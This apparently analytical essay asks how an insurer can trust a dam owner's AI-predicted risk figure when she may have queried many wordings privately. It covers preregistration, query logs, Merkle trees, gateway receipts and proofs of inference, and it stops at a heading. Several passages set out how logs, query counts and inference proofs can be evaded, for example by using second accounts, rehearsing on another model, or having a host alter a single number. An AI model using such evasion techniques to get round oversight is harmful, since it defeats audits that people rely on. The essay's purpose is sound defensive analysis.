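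Demanding more favourable answers wouldn't work either. A query with lengthy reasoning costs about $0.26 at GPT-6 Astra's prices, so an owner who stands to save $10,000 would gain about 38,000 times the cost of a query. At that ratio, in Felgenhauer and Schulte's model with experiments that are right seven times out of eight, the insurer would have to demand more than 4,800 favourable results. But the owner could ask one slanted question in that many different wordings for about $1,250, whatever the condition of her dam, and the answers would not be independent evidence.

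The insurer also cannot assume that a very favourable answer is credible in Dai and colleagues' sense. In their setting, the first experiment is public, so a sender who gets the best possible result from it has no reason to search further. An owner who privately gets 4 per cent may have kept querying until an answer fell below the insurer's cut-off. Unless the insurer saw her first query, she is more like Arieli and Stewart's seller, whose single pass is weaker evidence than it appears.

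A known quota would still restore credibility. If the owner can make only five queries and shows all five answers, the insurer knows that there was no sixth. Even if four of the queries were about arithmetic, the insurer would know that she asked about the dam only once. The quota would have to cover every account and every copy of the predictor she could use, which is a separate technical problem.

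A reader can infer less from the query count alone than from the full set of answers. The table at the start of this section assumes she tried wordings at random. If she searched systematically instead, an insurer that knew only that she had made 12 queries would correct her figure by too little.

Even a complete record of a dam owner's queries wouldn't reveal a missing document. If she leaves out the seepage report, she needs only one query, and her record would look perfect. The disclosure models fit this case better, because the report is evidence about the dam that the owner has and the insurer lacks. Here the insurer needs to know how many documents exist. If it knows there are ten inspection reports, it can ask for all ten and have the predictor consider them together.

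When the number of queries is unknown and almost unlimited, a reader has good reason to discount the reported answer, but not to ignore it. In Felgenhauer and Schulte's model, favourable results are worthless if experiments are free, but the dam's owner can only get answers within the range that acceptable wordings produce. If the typical answer for a dam is 40 per cent and the standard deviation is 0.5, the lowest of 1,000 answers would still be about 12 per cent. If she reports 4.2 per cent, it is therefore very unlikely that the typical answer for her dam is 40 per cent.

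An insurer with access to the predictor and the documents can avoid much of this guesswork by asking the question itself. An insurer without access has to adjust every owner's figure in the same way. If it assumes 1,000 queries, an honest owner who asked once and got 4.2 per cent will pay the premium for a risk of 18 per cent, so she has a strong reason to want proof of how many times she asked.

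## Registering queries when the model can already be asked

An honest dam owner could try to prove that she asked only once by registering her query. Before asking, she would publicly record her question and how she will report the answer. But registration proves less for a query than for a scientific study, because she may already have tried the query in private.

### Why a dated plan proves less about a query

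Preregistration relies on the data not existing yet. If Beall and Tracy had registered a colour grouping and a set of cycle days before recruiting anyone, they couldn't have known which grouping would by chance give the strongest result in their sample. Readers could also have compared the date of the plan with the date of the first questionnaire.

The owner can query a committed predictor as soon as its makers release it. On Monday she could try forty wordings, on Tuesday register the one that returned 7 per cent, and on Wednesday formally put that wording to the predictor. Her registration would be genuine and her report would match it. Because the predictor is fixed and keeps no memory, she would already know the answer when she registered.

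*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) describes the same weakness in research that uses language models to label data. A researcher can try prompts on a released model until one gives the result she wants, and then register that prompt.

Researchers register many clinical trials late too. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* found that researchers had registered only 698 of 1,091 trials (64 per cent) in advance. An outsider can spot a late registration by comparing its date with the trial's start date, but a private query has no public start date.

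Registration still helps an owner who hasn't asked yet. It stops her from rewording the question after an unwelcome answer, and it settles how she will report the result. It won't persuade an insurer who suspects she had already queried the model, unless a reliable log of her queries shows that she hadn't.

### Registering for a model that doesn't exist yet

Thomas and colleagues restore the missing time order by using a model that nobody can query yet. Their protocol has four steps:

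1. The researcher works out her procedure on current models, trying as many prompts as she likes.
2. She registers the prompts, settings, statistical test and rules for unusable answers, along with a rule that says which future models are eligible.
3. She waits until a company releases an eligible model.
4. She runs the registered procedure on the first one released and reports the result.

The eligibility rule has to be precise enough for a third party to apply to any new release. It might name model families and set limits on price, benchmark scores or the share of unusable answers. It also has to specify how to treat new families. Otherwise the researcher could run her procedure on a new model, dislike the result and decide the model didn't count.

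The researcher can't search for a prompt that works on the future model, but she can register one that worked on a current model and hope it works again. To find out how often it would, Thomas and colleagues tested 20 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI on two tasks where they knew there was no effect. They used 11 configurations, each a prompt with its settings. Some prompts were neutral, while others nudged the model towards the desired answer, for example by describing a diet programme as promising.

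In the peer review task, the models classified each of 100 reviews as written by a person or an AI. The reviews dated from 2020, before chatbots were widely available, so the true share of AI-written reviews was presumably zero. Thomas and colleagues counted a configuration as a successful manipulation if the model labelled at least 3 per cent of the reviews as AI-written.

The other task used 100 pairs of food diaries, each covering two consecutive days in one person's life. The model had to identify the day on which the person had consumed fewer calories. The researchers imagined that a diet programme had started between the two days, so a dishonest researcher would want the later day to come out lower. The later day was actually lower in 49 of the 100 pairs. For this task, the researchers set the threshold for a successful manipulation at 53 per cent.

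With the peer reviews, 23 combinations of model and configuration reached the bar. In 17 of them (74 per cent), the same configuration failed on the next model released. With the food diaries, 44 combinations reached the bar, and the same configuration failed on the next model in 32 of them (73 per cent).

Thomas and colleagues also followed their own protocol. They registered the experiment on 25 March 2026, and xAI released Grok 4.20 six days later. Of the seven configurations that had succeeded on GPT 5.4, the last model before the registration, six failed on Grok 4.20.

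A more strategic researcher might register the configuration with the highest score on the current model, or the one that had succeeded most often so far. At least 60 per cent of manipulations still failed under either strategy. At least half failed within each company's models, though some of those groups contained very few cases.

The wait was usually short. Someone who registered on a random day between August 2025 and May 2026 would have waited 14.5 days on average for the next eligible model, with a median of 10.3 days. The longest gap, over the winter holidays, lasted 49 days.

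### How much of the food diary result is noise

A bar of 53 per cent is easy to reach by chance with only 100 items. If a model guessed at random on each pair of days, its score would have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and it would reach 53 per cent about 31 per cent of the time. A one-sided test at the 5 per cent level requires 59 per cent. Thomas and colleagues acknowledge this and say they chose the lower bar to detect a shift of about three points, but a bar this low can also lead to ordinary noise being counted as manipulation.

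Their published results make it possible to check how often a configuration reached the bar whether or not it had worked on the previous model:

| | Peer reviews | Food diaries |
|---|---|---|
| Combinations with usable answers | 197 | 184 |
| Reached the bar | 23 (12%) | 44 (24%) |
| Reached it again on the next model | 6 of 23 (26%) | 12 of 44 (27%) |
| Reached it on the next model after falling short | 16 of 163 (10%) | 31 of 129 (24%) |
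| Models with at least one success | 12 of 19 | 15 of 18 |

With the food diaries, a configuration that had just succeeded succeeded again 27 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for one that had just failed. That difference could easily be due to chance. Even if every success had been due to chance, about three-quarters would have "failed to carry over", almost exactly the share that did. The preregistered run has the same problem, because six of its seven cases came from the food diaries.

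Other details suggest noise too. Only two of the 184 scores reached 59 per cent, both with Gemini 3.1 Pro, whereas coin tossing would have produced about eight. Two configurations used the same neutral prompt at temperature zero and differed only in top-p, a setting that excludes less likely words. At temperature zero a model should always choose its most likely next word, so top-p should have made almost no difference. Yet for four of the 18 models, one of these configurations reached the bar and the other didn't.

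Some prompts may have had a lasting effect, since ten of the 12 repeat successes came from two configurations, the low top-p version of the neutral prompt and a prompt with a few worked examples. But the low top-p version succeeded again in five of seven cases, while a nearly identical configuration did so in none of five, so at least part of this pattern is probably luck. Singling out two configurations after looking at the results is also a forking path. The prompt with worked examples succeeded again in five of eight cases and would be sensible to test on new data.

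The peer reviews provide better evidence because a model that labels a 2020 review as AI-written has almost certainly made a mistake. On these reviews, configurations that had succeeded on one model succeeded on the next 26 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for those that had failed. Some of the manipulation therefore carried over, although most of it didn't. The 74 per cent failure rate among previously successful configurations is based on only 23 cases, so its 95 per cent confidence interval is wide, from about 54 to 88 per cent.

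The reason for registering early still holds. Someone free to search all 11 configurations after a model's release could have found a false effect in the food diaries with 15 of the 18 models that gave usable answers. Someone who had registered one successful configuration in advance would have found a false effect 27 per cent of the time. Committing in advance produces that reduction, as in ordinary preregistration, and would do so even if every success were pure noise. With a threshold of 59 per cent, the false alarm rate would have been much lower.

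The food diaries contain little sign of a wording that reliably pushes answers in one direction, so they can't show what happens to one that does. The dam owner's case involves such a wording. If formal engineering language lowers the predicted risk on one model, it may well do so on the next.

Thomas and colleagues also argue that using a newer model is no substitute for registering. Four of the six models released after their registration still had at least one configuration that produced a false effect. But three of those four met only the lax bar for the food diaries, so the evidence is weaker than it looks. The reasoning is still sound, since anyone who can query the newer model can search its configurations.

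The protocol also has to detect real effects. Thomas and colleagues selected food diaries in which the later day really was lower in 55 to 95 per cent of pairs. Measuring with the next model confirmed these effects about as often as measuring again with the same model, so switching models didn't noticeably reduce the chance of finding a real effect.

### Why a committed predictor can't wait for its successor

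A researcher who uses a model to study food diaries wants to learn about the diaries, and the model is only her measuring instrument. If a better model comes out next month, she can use that one instead.

The dam owner and her insurer chose a particular predictor because its makers had committed to a fixed version before the question of her dam came up. If the owner and insurer wait for another model, they lose that reason to trust the answer. They would also have to trust the new model's makers, who could read the registered query and train the model to give the answer they preferred. Even if those makers were honest, their model might give a different answer because it had learned from more data.

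The protocol could work once for each committed predictor. If the owner registered her query before the predictor's release, she couldn't have tried it in advance. But the makers would need to fix the predictor before seeing the registrations, and most users will think of their questions only after the release.

She could instead register a query that depends on a document nobody has written yet. If engineers will inspect the dam next month, the owner can register a wording now and promise to attach their report as soon as it arrives. She can't know what the predictor will answer, but she can try different wordings with last year's report. If formal language lowers the answer by the same amount whatever the report contains, she can still choose the favourable wording in advance.

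### Reporting every registered wording

If the predictor has to stay the same, the owner can give up her choice of wording by registering a set of wordings and promising to report every answer. The equivalent in data analysis is multiverse analysis, in which researchers run all reasonable versions of an analysis and show the full range of results. Gelman helped to introduce the name in 2016, and the method resembles his advice to Wiebe to present all the relevant comparisons. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), who replicated 37 labelling tasks in *Large Language Model Hacking*, also recommend registering a model's configuration and reporting every combination tested.

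The owner can still choose which wordings go into the set. Suppose, as before, that the typical answer is 10 per cent and that answers to different wordings have a standard deviation of 0.5 in log-odds. She tries 200 wordings in private, registers the 20 with the lowest answers, and then reports all 20 as promised. The average of those answers is about 4.4 per cent, close to the 4.2 per cent she could expect from trying 20 wordings and reporting only the lowest answer.

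Agreement within a hand-picked set doesn't show what the versions left out would have produced, an objection Thomas and colleagues raise to robustness checks in general. The full set might still look more convincing than a single answer. All 20 would typically fall between about 2.7 and 5.5 per cent, so an insurer might conclude that wording hardly matters.

A rule for generating the set would leave her less room to choose wordings that suit her. If she had to list ten pairs of alternatives, such as "repair" and "remedial work", and report all 1,024 combinations, every wording that lowered the answer would appear alongside one that raised it. With the equal and independent effects assumed earlier, the average would stay at 10 per cent however much she had searched. She could still look for pairs in which both alternatives gave low answers, or use a narrow definition of "emergency" throughout.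 She also has to register how she will summarise the answers, because otherwise she could choose between the mean, the median and some other figure after seeing all 1,024.

### Drawing a wording at random

The owner could also register a numbered list of wordings and use a public random number, such as one from the following week's national lottery draw, to select one of them. She can try every wording in advance, but she can't know which one she'll have to report.

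Here too, she can choose which wordings go on the list. If she lists the 20 that gave the lowest answers out of 200, a random draw from them will on average give the same slanted answer as reporting all 20. With a fair list, the draw removes the bias, but her answer still depends on which wording is drawn. Reporting every answer reduces that chance variation, and extra queries cost so little that she would rarely have a good reason to report only one.

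A draw is more useful when the list is too long to run or doesn't exist yet. The owner could register an instruction for a language model to paraphrase her question, with the public random number determining the model's random choices. Nobody could then try the exact wording before the draw. But she could still test instructions with random numbers of her own and register one that tended to produce favourable paraphrases.

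She could also discard a draw if she dislikes the result. If she registers five fair lists, waits for five draws and cites only the lowest answer, she will report about 5.8 per cent on average. The registration must therefore commit her to publishing the answer, and the insurer must know about all five registrations.

### Asking someone else to write the question

An independent engineer could write the question instead, so that the owner could not choose the wording or slip in a narrow definition of "emergency". Of these methods, only this one directly addresses the question's meaning as well as its phrasing.

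The owner might still choose the engineer, just as a company chooses and pays its auditor. She could commission five engineers and use only the question with the lowest answer. If the insurer picks the engineer, the bias may favor the insurer instead. A registry could assign the engineer at random from a list that both sides accept, and publish the question before either side sees an answer.

If an engineer writes only one question, the answer also depends on luck in how it is worded. Asking the question in 20 wordings and reporting all the answers would reduce that dependence. A language model could easily write the wordings, but if its instruction is public and it always gives the same output, the dam's owner can see the questions in advance and could adjust the description of the dam that accompanies them.

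The choice of documents is harder to take away from her. An engineer who receives last year's favourable inspection and never learns about the seepage will write a fair question about an incomplete file. To prevent this, the engineer needs a list of the documents that ought to exist and the right to inspect the owner's records. Multiverse reporting and random draws can't correct for a missing report, because every wording of the question would omit it.

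### Registering a hundred queries and citing one

An owner who can query the predictor in private has no need to flood a registry with queries, because she can try different wordings first and register only the one whose answer she prefers. Flooding becomes worthwhile once a safeguard prevents her from knowing the answers in advance, because she can register many queries and then choose among the results.

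In the food diary experiment, a researcher who filed a separate registration for each of the 11 configurations before each model's release could have cited at least one false effect for 15 of the 18 models. The protocol would not have prevented this, because each registration's date would have been genuine.

Thomas and colleagues respond that this is a risk with every kind of preregistration, and that registries already have some defences. AsPredicted, a widely used registry, flags and blocks nearly identical submissions. The Open Science Framework, another registry, makes every registration public after an embargo.

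A filter for near-duplicates might work well on paraphrases, but the owner could get around it by using several registries or asking colleagues to file for her. Registering a scientific study also commits a researcher to a good deal of work if she means to carry it out, while a language model might write a one-page query registration in seconds.

An insurer would be better protected if the registry filed every entry under the dam's official name or number, and the owner had to publish the answer to every query she registered. If the insurer found 100 entries and only one answer, it would know that 99 answers were missing. But somebody would still have to check for missing answers, and the owner would need a reason to publish them.

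### What happened with clinical trials

A 2007 US law requires the sponsors of many clinical trials to post their results on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry, within a year of collecting the data on their main outcome. A rule that took effect in 2017 clarified which trials the law covers. The rule also allows the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines, to fine a sponsor more than $10,000 for each day of delay.

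DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, examined all 4,209 trials that clearly owed results under the rule by September 2019. Sponsors had posted results on time for 1,722 of them (40.9 per cent), and on time or late for 2,686 (63.8 per cent). The other 1,523 trials had no posted results. DeVito and colleagues estimated that the FDA could have collected more than $4 billion in fines, but they found no record of any fines.

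More recent figures are better, although each source counts trials differently:

| Trials | Share with results missing |
|---|---|
| US, September 2019, DeVito and colleagues | 36.2% |
| US, 2026, the FDA's own estimate | 29.6% |
| US, 2026, independent tracker | 21.5% |
| EU, first 234 trials due on a new registry | 41.9% |
| EU, late 2026, regulator's figure | under 10% |

In March 2026 the FDA sent messages to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials that appeared to lack results. TranspariMED, which campaigns for trial reporting, reports in *FDA prods more than 2,200 companies and universities over missing clinical trial* that the agency had by then sent eight formal warning letters and imposed no fines. It blames a badly written law that forces officials to search each trial's files to find out whether the law applies. Russo (2026) reports in *FDA issues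 noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* that the latest warning letters went to the drug companies Duchesnay and Addex in October.

European sponsors started badly under a law that came into force in 2022. Of the first 234 trials that owed results on the new European registry, 116 reported on time, 20 reported late and 98 published nothing of substance (Bruckner, *Half of clinical trials of medicines in Europe violate new transparency law*). Bruckner, who founded TranspariMED and led the study, also found 47 supposed results documents that omitted some of the main outcomes, the number of participants, or both.

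After the study came out, the EU's regulator, the European Medicines Agency, began publishing the share of results that were missing. It also offered sponsors email reminders in addition to the registry's automatic ones. Bruckner (2026) notes in *European Medicines Agency takes multiple steps to improve clinical trial reporting* that the agency's own figure for missing results was below 10 per cent by November. But regulators apparently still don't check whether the documents contain what the law requires, so some of the improvement may come from empty files.

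A query registry could fail in the same ways. An entry that reads only "ask the predictor about the dam's safety" would fit any of the owner's forty wordings, so the registry would have to reject entries that don't give the full text, context and settings. A rule that every registered query needs a published answer would also spare officials from working out which entries it covers.

DeVito and colleagues found that the odds of reporting trial results on time were almost 12 times as high for sponsors with the most registered trials as for those with the fewest, after adjusting for other differences. Tidmarsh, in *FDA Focuses on Closing the Clinical Trial Reporting Gap for Research Integrity*, suggests that dedicated staff help to explain why large companies outperform universities. For registered queries, software could do the work of such staff by automatically sending each query to the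 predictor and publishing the answer.

Missing answers are also easier to recover than missing trial results. If the owner registers 100 complete queries and publishes only one answer, the insurer can ask the predictor the other 99. At GPT-6 Astra's prices, this would cost about $26 even with lengthy reasoning. It works only if the predictor is still available and the insurer has every document the queries refer to.

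## What an audit log of queries can and cannot prove

A registered query would count for more if the dam owner could also show the insurer a reliable log with no earlier queries about her dam. The insurer would need the log to have integrity, meaning that nobody has altered or removed an entry after it was logged, and completeness, meaning that no query is missing. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, points out that financial auditors similarly distinguish checking that the events in the books happened from checking that the books leave none out.

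Cryptography makes it very hard to tamper with a log unnoticed. It is much less useful for showing that the log is complete, because the owner can leave out a query without changing any existing entry.

### Hash chains

A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint of fixed length. SHA-256, a common one, produces 32 bytes. Changing a single character gives a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same SHA-256 fingerprint.

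*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a simple append-only log built from such hashes. Each entry contains an event, the time, some identifiers and the hash of the previous entry. The entry's own hash is computed from the event and that previous hash. The first entry has no predecessor, so it uses the fixed word "GENESIS" in place of the previous hash. If someone edits entry 2, its hash changes and no longer matches the copy in entry 3. A short program can recompute the chain from the beginning and report the first mismatch.

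A chain does not stop its keeper from editing entry 2 and recomputing every later hash. The keeper can also delete the newest entries, and the shorter chain will still pass the check. Both tricks fail if an outsider holds a checkpoint. If the insurer wrote down the latest hash on Monday, that hash must still appear in the chain on Tuesday.

Hash chains are awkward to check when many customers share a log. To confirm that the owner's entry leads to the latest hash, the insurer would have to work through every later entry, most of which would belong to other customers.

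### A log with four entries

A Merkle tree solves this by hashing the entries in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, until only one hash is left, called the root. Suppose a log has four entries with hashes h₁, h₂, h₃ and h₄, and H is the hash function. The host computes:

- h₁₂ = H(h₁, h₂)
- h₃₄ = H(h₃, h₄)
- R₄ = H(h₁₂, h₃₄)

The host signs and publishes the root, R₄, which is 32 bytes long however many entries the log has.

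Suppose entry 3 is the owner's query. To prove it is in the log, she gives the insurer the entry, h₄ and h₁₂. The insurer hashes the entry to get h₃, combines that with h₄ to get h₃₄, and combines h₁₂ with h₃₄. If the result equals R₄, the entry is in the log. This inclusion proof reveals nothing about the other three entries except two hashes, and a log with a million entries would need only about 20 hashes.

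A consistency proof shows that the host has only added to the log. Suppose the insurer saved the root R₃ = H(h₁₂, h₃) on Monday, when the log had three entries. On Tuesday the host adds entry 4, publishes the new root R₄, and sends the insurer h₁₂, h₃ and h₄. The insurer checks that H(h₁₂, h₃) equals R₃ and that H(h₁₂, H(h₃, h₄)) equals R₄. If the host had replaced entry 2 overnight, h₁₂ would be different, and no set of hashes would pass both checks.

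The host could still keep two logs and show the insurer only one. To catch this, people who receive roots from the same host have to compare those roots.

None of this takes much computing power. *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments* (2026) reports a Merkle-tree system for small networked devices that handles more than 130,000 entries a second.

The established model is Certificate Transparency, which protects the certificates that websites use to prove their identity to browsers. The companies that issue these certificates, called certification authorities, may issue one to an impostor by mistake or after a break-in. Certificate Transparency puts certificates in public Merkle-tree logs, where a site's real owner can spot one they never requested. *RFC 9162* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling), which defines version 2.0, says the intent is that browsers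 and other clients will eventually refuse certificates missing from the logs.

A log may take some time to add a certificate, so it first issues a signed timestamp, which is a promise to include the certificate within a set period. IETF's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (2021) explains that anyone who has seen the timestamp can later demand an inclusion proof, and that a log that can't supply one has failed to include the certificate as promised.

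Browsers can enforce logging by refusing unlogged certificates, because an impostor gains nothing from a certificate until a browser accepts it. But the owner benefits from a query as soon as she reads the answer. If she makes thirty-nine queries outside the log and one inside it, she will send the insurer only the logged one, so the insurer will see no unlogged query to refuse.

### What each entry should contain

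An insurer would need these fields to use the log for detecting selective reporting:

| Field | What the insurer can do with it |
|---|---|
| Model identifier, ideally a hash of the weights | Check that the answer came from the committed version |
| Full query, with attached documents and settings | Repeat the query, and notice a narrow definition or a missing report |
| Answer | Check that the owner reported it correctly |
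| Time | See whether any query came before the registration |
| Account | Find other queries by the same customer |
| Serial number | Notice gaps |

The settings should include the random seed, if there is one, and any hidden instructions the host adds to the query. A vague description of the query would be little use. Zhao finds a similar weakness in a 2026 draft standard for the identity of AI agents, whose minimum audit fields cover the action an agent requested but not details such as the recipient of an email.

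Chat services complicate the numbering. *VCT* (2026), which proposes verifiable transcripts for conversations with language models, notes that users can edit an old prompt, regenerate an answer or delete a conversation, so a transcript doesn't fit neatly into one linear log. The simplest rule is to give every regenerated answer its own entry and serial number, and a deletion should add an entry instead of removing one. Otherwise the owner could regenerate an answer forty times and appear to have asked only once.

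### Why an intact log can still be incomplete

Suppose the owner keeps her own log, with signatures and a hash chain, and it contains one query about the dam. The log would be identical if she had made forty queries and logged only one, so no check on the log alone can show whether she made others. Zhao proves this for any log that the party under audit writes. Checkpoints held by outsiders don't help, because they cover only the entries that party chose to submit.

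An independent record of a second query disproves a user's claim that she asked the predictor only once, even if other records are missing. To support the claim, she needs an independent record that would have captured any second query and shows none.

Zhao describes a made-up company whose AI agent sends emails. The agent's log passes every cryptographic check and contains three emails, but the company's mail gateway recorded four from the same account. The agent may have sent the fourth without logging it, or a person may have used the account. Zhao also cites an experiment with 28 deliberate omissions and fabrications in the records that an agent's software kept about itself. A hash chain over those records flagged none of the 28, while a log kept outside the software flagged all of them.

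A log can look complete even if the owner has made other queries through a downloaded copy of the predictor, a second account or a colleague's account. She can also test wordings on a similar model until she finds one that gives low answers, then submit only that wording to the committed predictor.

### Signed receipts from a single gateway

Suppose the makers keep the weights on one host, and every query must pass through a single gateway, a program that forwards queries and returns answers. The gateway attaches a signed receipt to each answer, with the answer's serial number and the number of related queries that came before it. The insurer ignores any answer without a receipt. If the owner reports her seventeenth answer about the dam, its receipt will show sixteen earlier queries. This count is much like the known quota that makes a sender's evidence credible in the economists' models,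 except that the gateway doesn't limit the number of queries.

The gateway has to store each entry before it releases the answer. *No Decision Without a Record* (2026) measures a similar design for AI agents, in which the software that authorises an agent's actions does so only after safely storing a record. A gateway that stores entries first may occasionally record a query whose answer never reaches the owner, for example because the connection drops. Her count would then be one too high, but no answer would go uncounted.

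The insurer also has to trust whoever runs the gateway. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, rejects signed receipts as a check on AI providers because the provider is the one the customer suspects of cheating. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) makes a similar objection to the log checks in Amazon's CloudTrail service, which fail if Amazon is a party to the dispute. In the dam's case the insurer suspects the owner, so a host with no stake in the insurance is a reasonable witness. A host would be a poor witness in a case like the New York Times lawsuit, where it is the defendant.

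### Which queries are related

The receipt is useful only if the gateway counts the right queries, and no available rule does this reliably. Counting every query from an account is simple, but an engineering firm may send thousands a month, nearly all about other things. An honest firm's receipt would then look worse than that of an owner who opened an account for one search.

The gateway could instead count queries that give the dam's official number. The owner could avoid being counted by describing "an earth dam, 40 metres high, completed in 1962" instead of giving the number. Matching attached files by their hashes would fail if she changed one character in the inspection report.

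A language model could be used to check whether two queries concern the same matter, and would probably catch most paraphrases. Other cases would be harder to classify. If a dam's owner asks about the spillway gates on Monday and the whole dam on Thursday, she may be searching for a favourable answer or doing ordinary engineering work. She could also test the model to find descriptions vague enough to avoid being matched but specific enough to be useful.

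Counting queries by dam rather than by customer would include those her colleagues make on her behalf. But a buyer who wanted to cast doubt on her report could inflate the count by making a thousand queries himself. The gateway could separate the counts by verified identity, but her total would again omit her consultants' queries.

### Rehearsing on another model

Even a perfect count would cover only queries to the committed predictor. The owner could first test wordings on another model, and how much she gains from this depends on how far the same wordings lower both models' answers. Suppose, as in the earlier calculations, that the typical answer is 10 per cent and that each model's answers vary across wordings with a standard deviation of 0.5 in log-odds. She tries 100 wordings on the other model, picks the one that gives the lowest answer and uses it to ask the committed predictor once.

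| Correlation between the wording effects | Answer she can expect from her single logged query |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 5.6% |
| 0.8 | 3.9% |
| 1 | 3.1% |

If the correlation is 0.5, the rehearsal helps her slightly more than five random queries to the committed predictor would. Her receipt still shows no earlier queries, because a gateway cannot count queries to a model that somebody else runs. The true correlation is unknown. Thomas and colleagues found that most manipulations failed on the next model released, but their test was noisy, and models from the same family may agree more closely.

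### Proving that an answer came from the stated weights

A single gateway requires keeping the weights secret, so the insurer can't run the predictor independently. The insurer can repeat a query through the gateway, but a dishonest host could give the same altered answer twice. Researchers have developed several ways to check that an answer came from a particular set of weights, some without revealing the weights.

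The easiest way to check a logged answer is to repeat the computation. But even a fixed predictor can give different answers to the same query, because ordinary graphics chips add numbers in an order that varies with the workload, which produces small rounding differences. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which the same query, sent 1,000 times to a model set to always pick the most likely token, produced 80 different outputs.

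Karvonen and colleagues deal with this by fixing the random seed. A verifier with the same weights, query and seed runs the host's answer through the model and compares each token with the one it would have chosen. More than 98 per cent of tokens match when both are honest. A mismatch counts for more if the verifier scored its own choice much higher than the host's token. The method could distinguish a model from a copy compressed to 4-bit numbers almost perfectly within 300 tokens, without extra work for the host. Subtler changes took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect, and a slight change in randomness was hard to detect in one model when the verifier allowed for different types of chip.

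A 500-token answer from the dam predictor would therefore be long enough to reveal a heavily compressed model, but might not reveal a subtler change. The verifier also needs the weights. If an independent auditor holds a copy for this purpose, the insurer has to trust the auditor not to let the owner use it.

With a cryptographic proof, an auditor can check an answer without a copy of the weights. The host publishes a commitment to the weights, such as a Merkle root, and attaches to each answer a proof that the committed weights produced it. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) proves a 32-billion-parameter model's computation on a 4,096-token sequence in 92.5 seconds on one graphics card. This takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model and costs about 6.4 cents. The proof is 135 MiB, takes 19 seconds to check on one processor core, and has an error bound of 2⁻¹⁰³, or about one in 10³¹.

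Solberg replaces the model's usual arithmetic with whole-number arithmetic to make exact proofs possible. On one standard text set, the converted model's top choice of token matched the original's at only 86.3 per cent of positions, although converted versions of two newer models scored within 1.7 points of the originals on tests of knowledge and arithmetic. A predictor's makers would have to commit to the converted version, because the original might give a different probability. The proofs also leak some information about the weights, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal a secret model.

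Anthropic's FlashProve hides the weights. Solberg says it works on a model with about 400 billion parameters and produces a proof of about 18.8 MB per request. By default, each proof covers one token, the model's top choice after the given text. That might suit a predictor that returns only a number, but not one that reasons at length first. According to Song, generating the proof takes 71 to 93 times as long as an ordinary server takes to process the same text.

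Proving only a random sample of the computation is faster. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) checks five pieces of a small model, chosen at random from 45, along with the first and last pieces. This takes 22 per cent of the time needed for a full proof. If the host tampered with one of the 45, the check would have a one in nine chance of finding it. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) also accepts weaker guarantees in exchange for speed, and recommends this for repeated audits, where a cheating host has to escape detection many times.

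Song's design also samples, and it works with the model's normal arithmetic. In tests on five models, it wrongly rejected none of about 3.8 million pieces of honestly performed computation. But at the default settings, a host could skip just under half of the computation, or replace just under half of the tokens, and still pass every time. Lowering that limit to 10 per cent would take 6.6 times as many samples. Song designed the system to catch hosts that save money by running a cheaper model, and explicitly excludes small changes to the output from what it is meant to detect. Changing "12" to "7" in the dam predictor's answer would be such a change.

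| Method | Reported cost | What could escape it |
|---|---|---|
| Replay with a shared seed (Karvonen and colleagues) | One further pass by the verifier | Subtle changes in short answers |
| Exact proof (Solberg) | 41 to 50 times the original computation | Practically nothing, for the converted model |
| Random pieces (*Seal, Then Sample*) | 22% of a full proof | Tampering in pieces not drawn |
| Random pieces, normal arithmetic (Song) | 450 seconds for a model with 0.6 billion parameters | Small changes, including to a single number |

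These methods can show that the host was honest, but not how the owner chose among her answers, since all forty would come with equally valid proofs. The methods help detect selective reporting only indirectly. They would let makers commit to a predictor without publishing its weights, and a gateway can count queries only if the weights stay private.

### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act requires logs only for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 12, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires these systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks, monitor the system after its release and oversee its operation. The article sets minimum fields, including the start and end of each use and the input that led to a match, only for remote biometric identification systems. It doesn't require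 a query count for any system.

Article 19 requires providers, the companies that develop a system or put their name on it, to keep the logs they control. Article 26 places a similar duty on deployers, the organisations that use the system. Both must generally keep the logs for at least six months.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to take effect for most high-risk systems in August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. The amendments left the wording of Articles 12, 19 and 26 unchanged. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the amendments appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and took effect three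 days later.

Technical standards are also late. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* reports that only one harmonised standard for the Act, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026. Zhao lists a European logging standard as awaiting approval in September.

Systems on the market before the new dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A committed predictor is meant never to change, so a high-risk one released before December 2027 could stay exempt for as long as people use it.

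The dam predictor would probably not count as high-risk in any case. Annex III covers the pricing of life and health insurance for individuals, but not insurance for structures. It also covers safety components used in operating water and electricity supplies, which might include software that controls a dam's gates, but a forecast sent to an insurer is a different use.

Even where the Act applies, it doesn't give the reader of a report access to the logs. Authorities can demand information, and the 2026 amendments let the EU's AI Office order the companies it supervises to keep any data it needs to check compliance. Bodies that protect fundamental rights can get documents through the national authorities. Article 86 entitles people affected by some high-risk decisions to an explanation of the AI system's role, but that explanation doesn't have to mention abandoned queries. The insurer would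 have to get access through its contract with the owner, for example by making a gateway receipt a condition of cover.

### Confidentiality and bare counts

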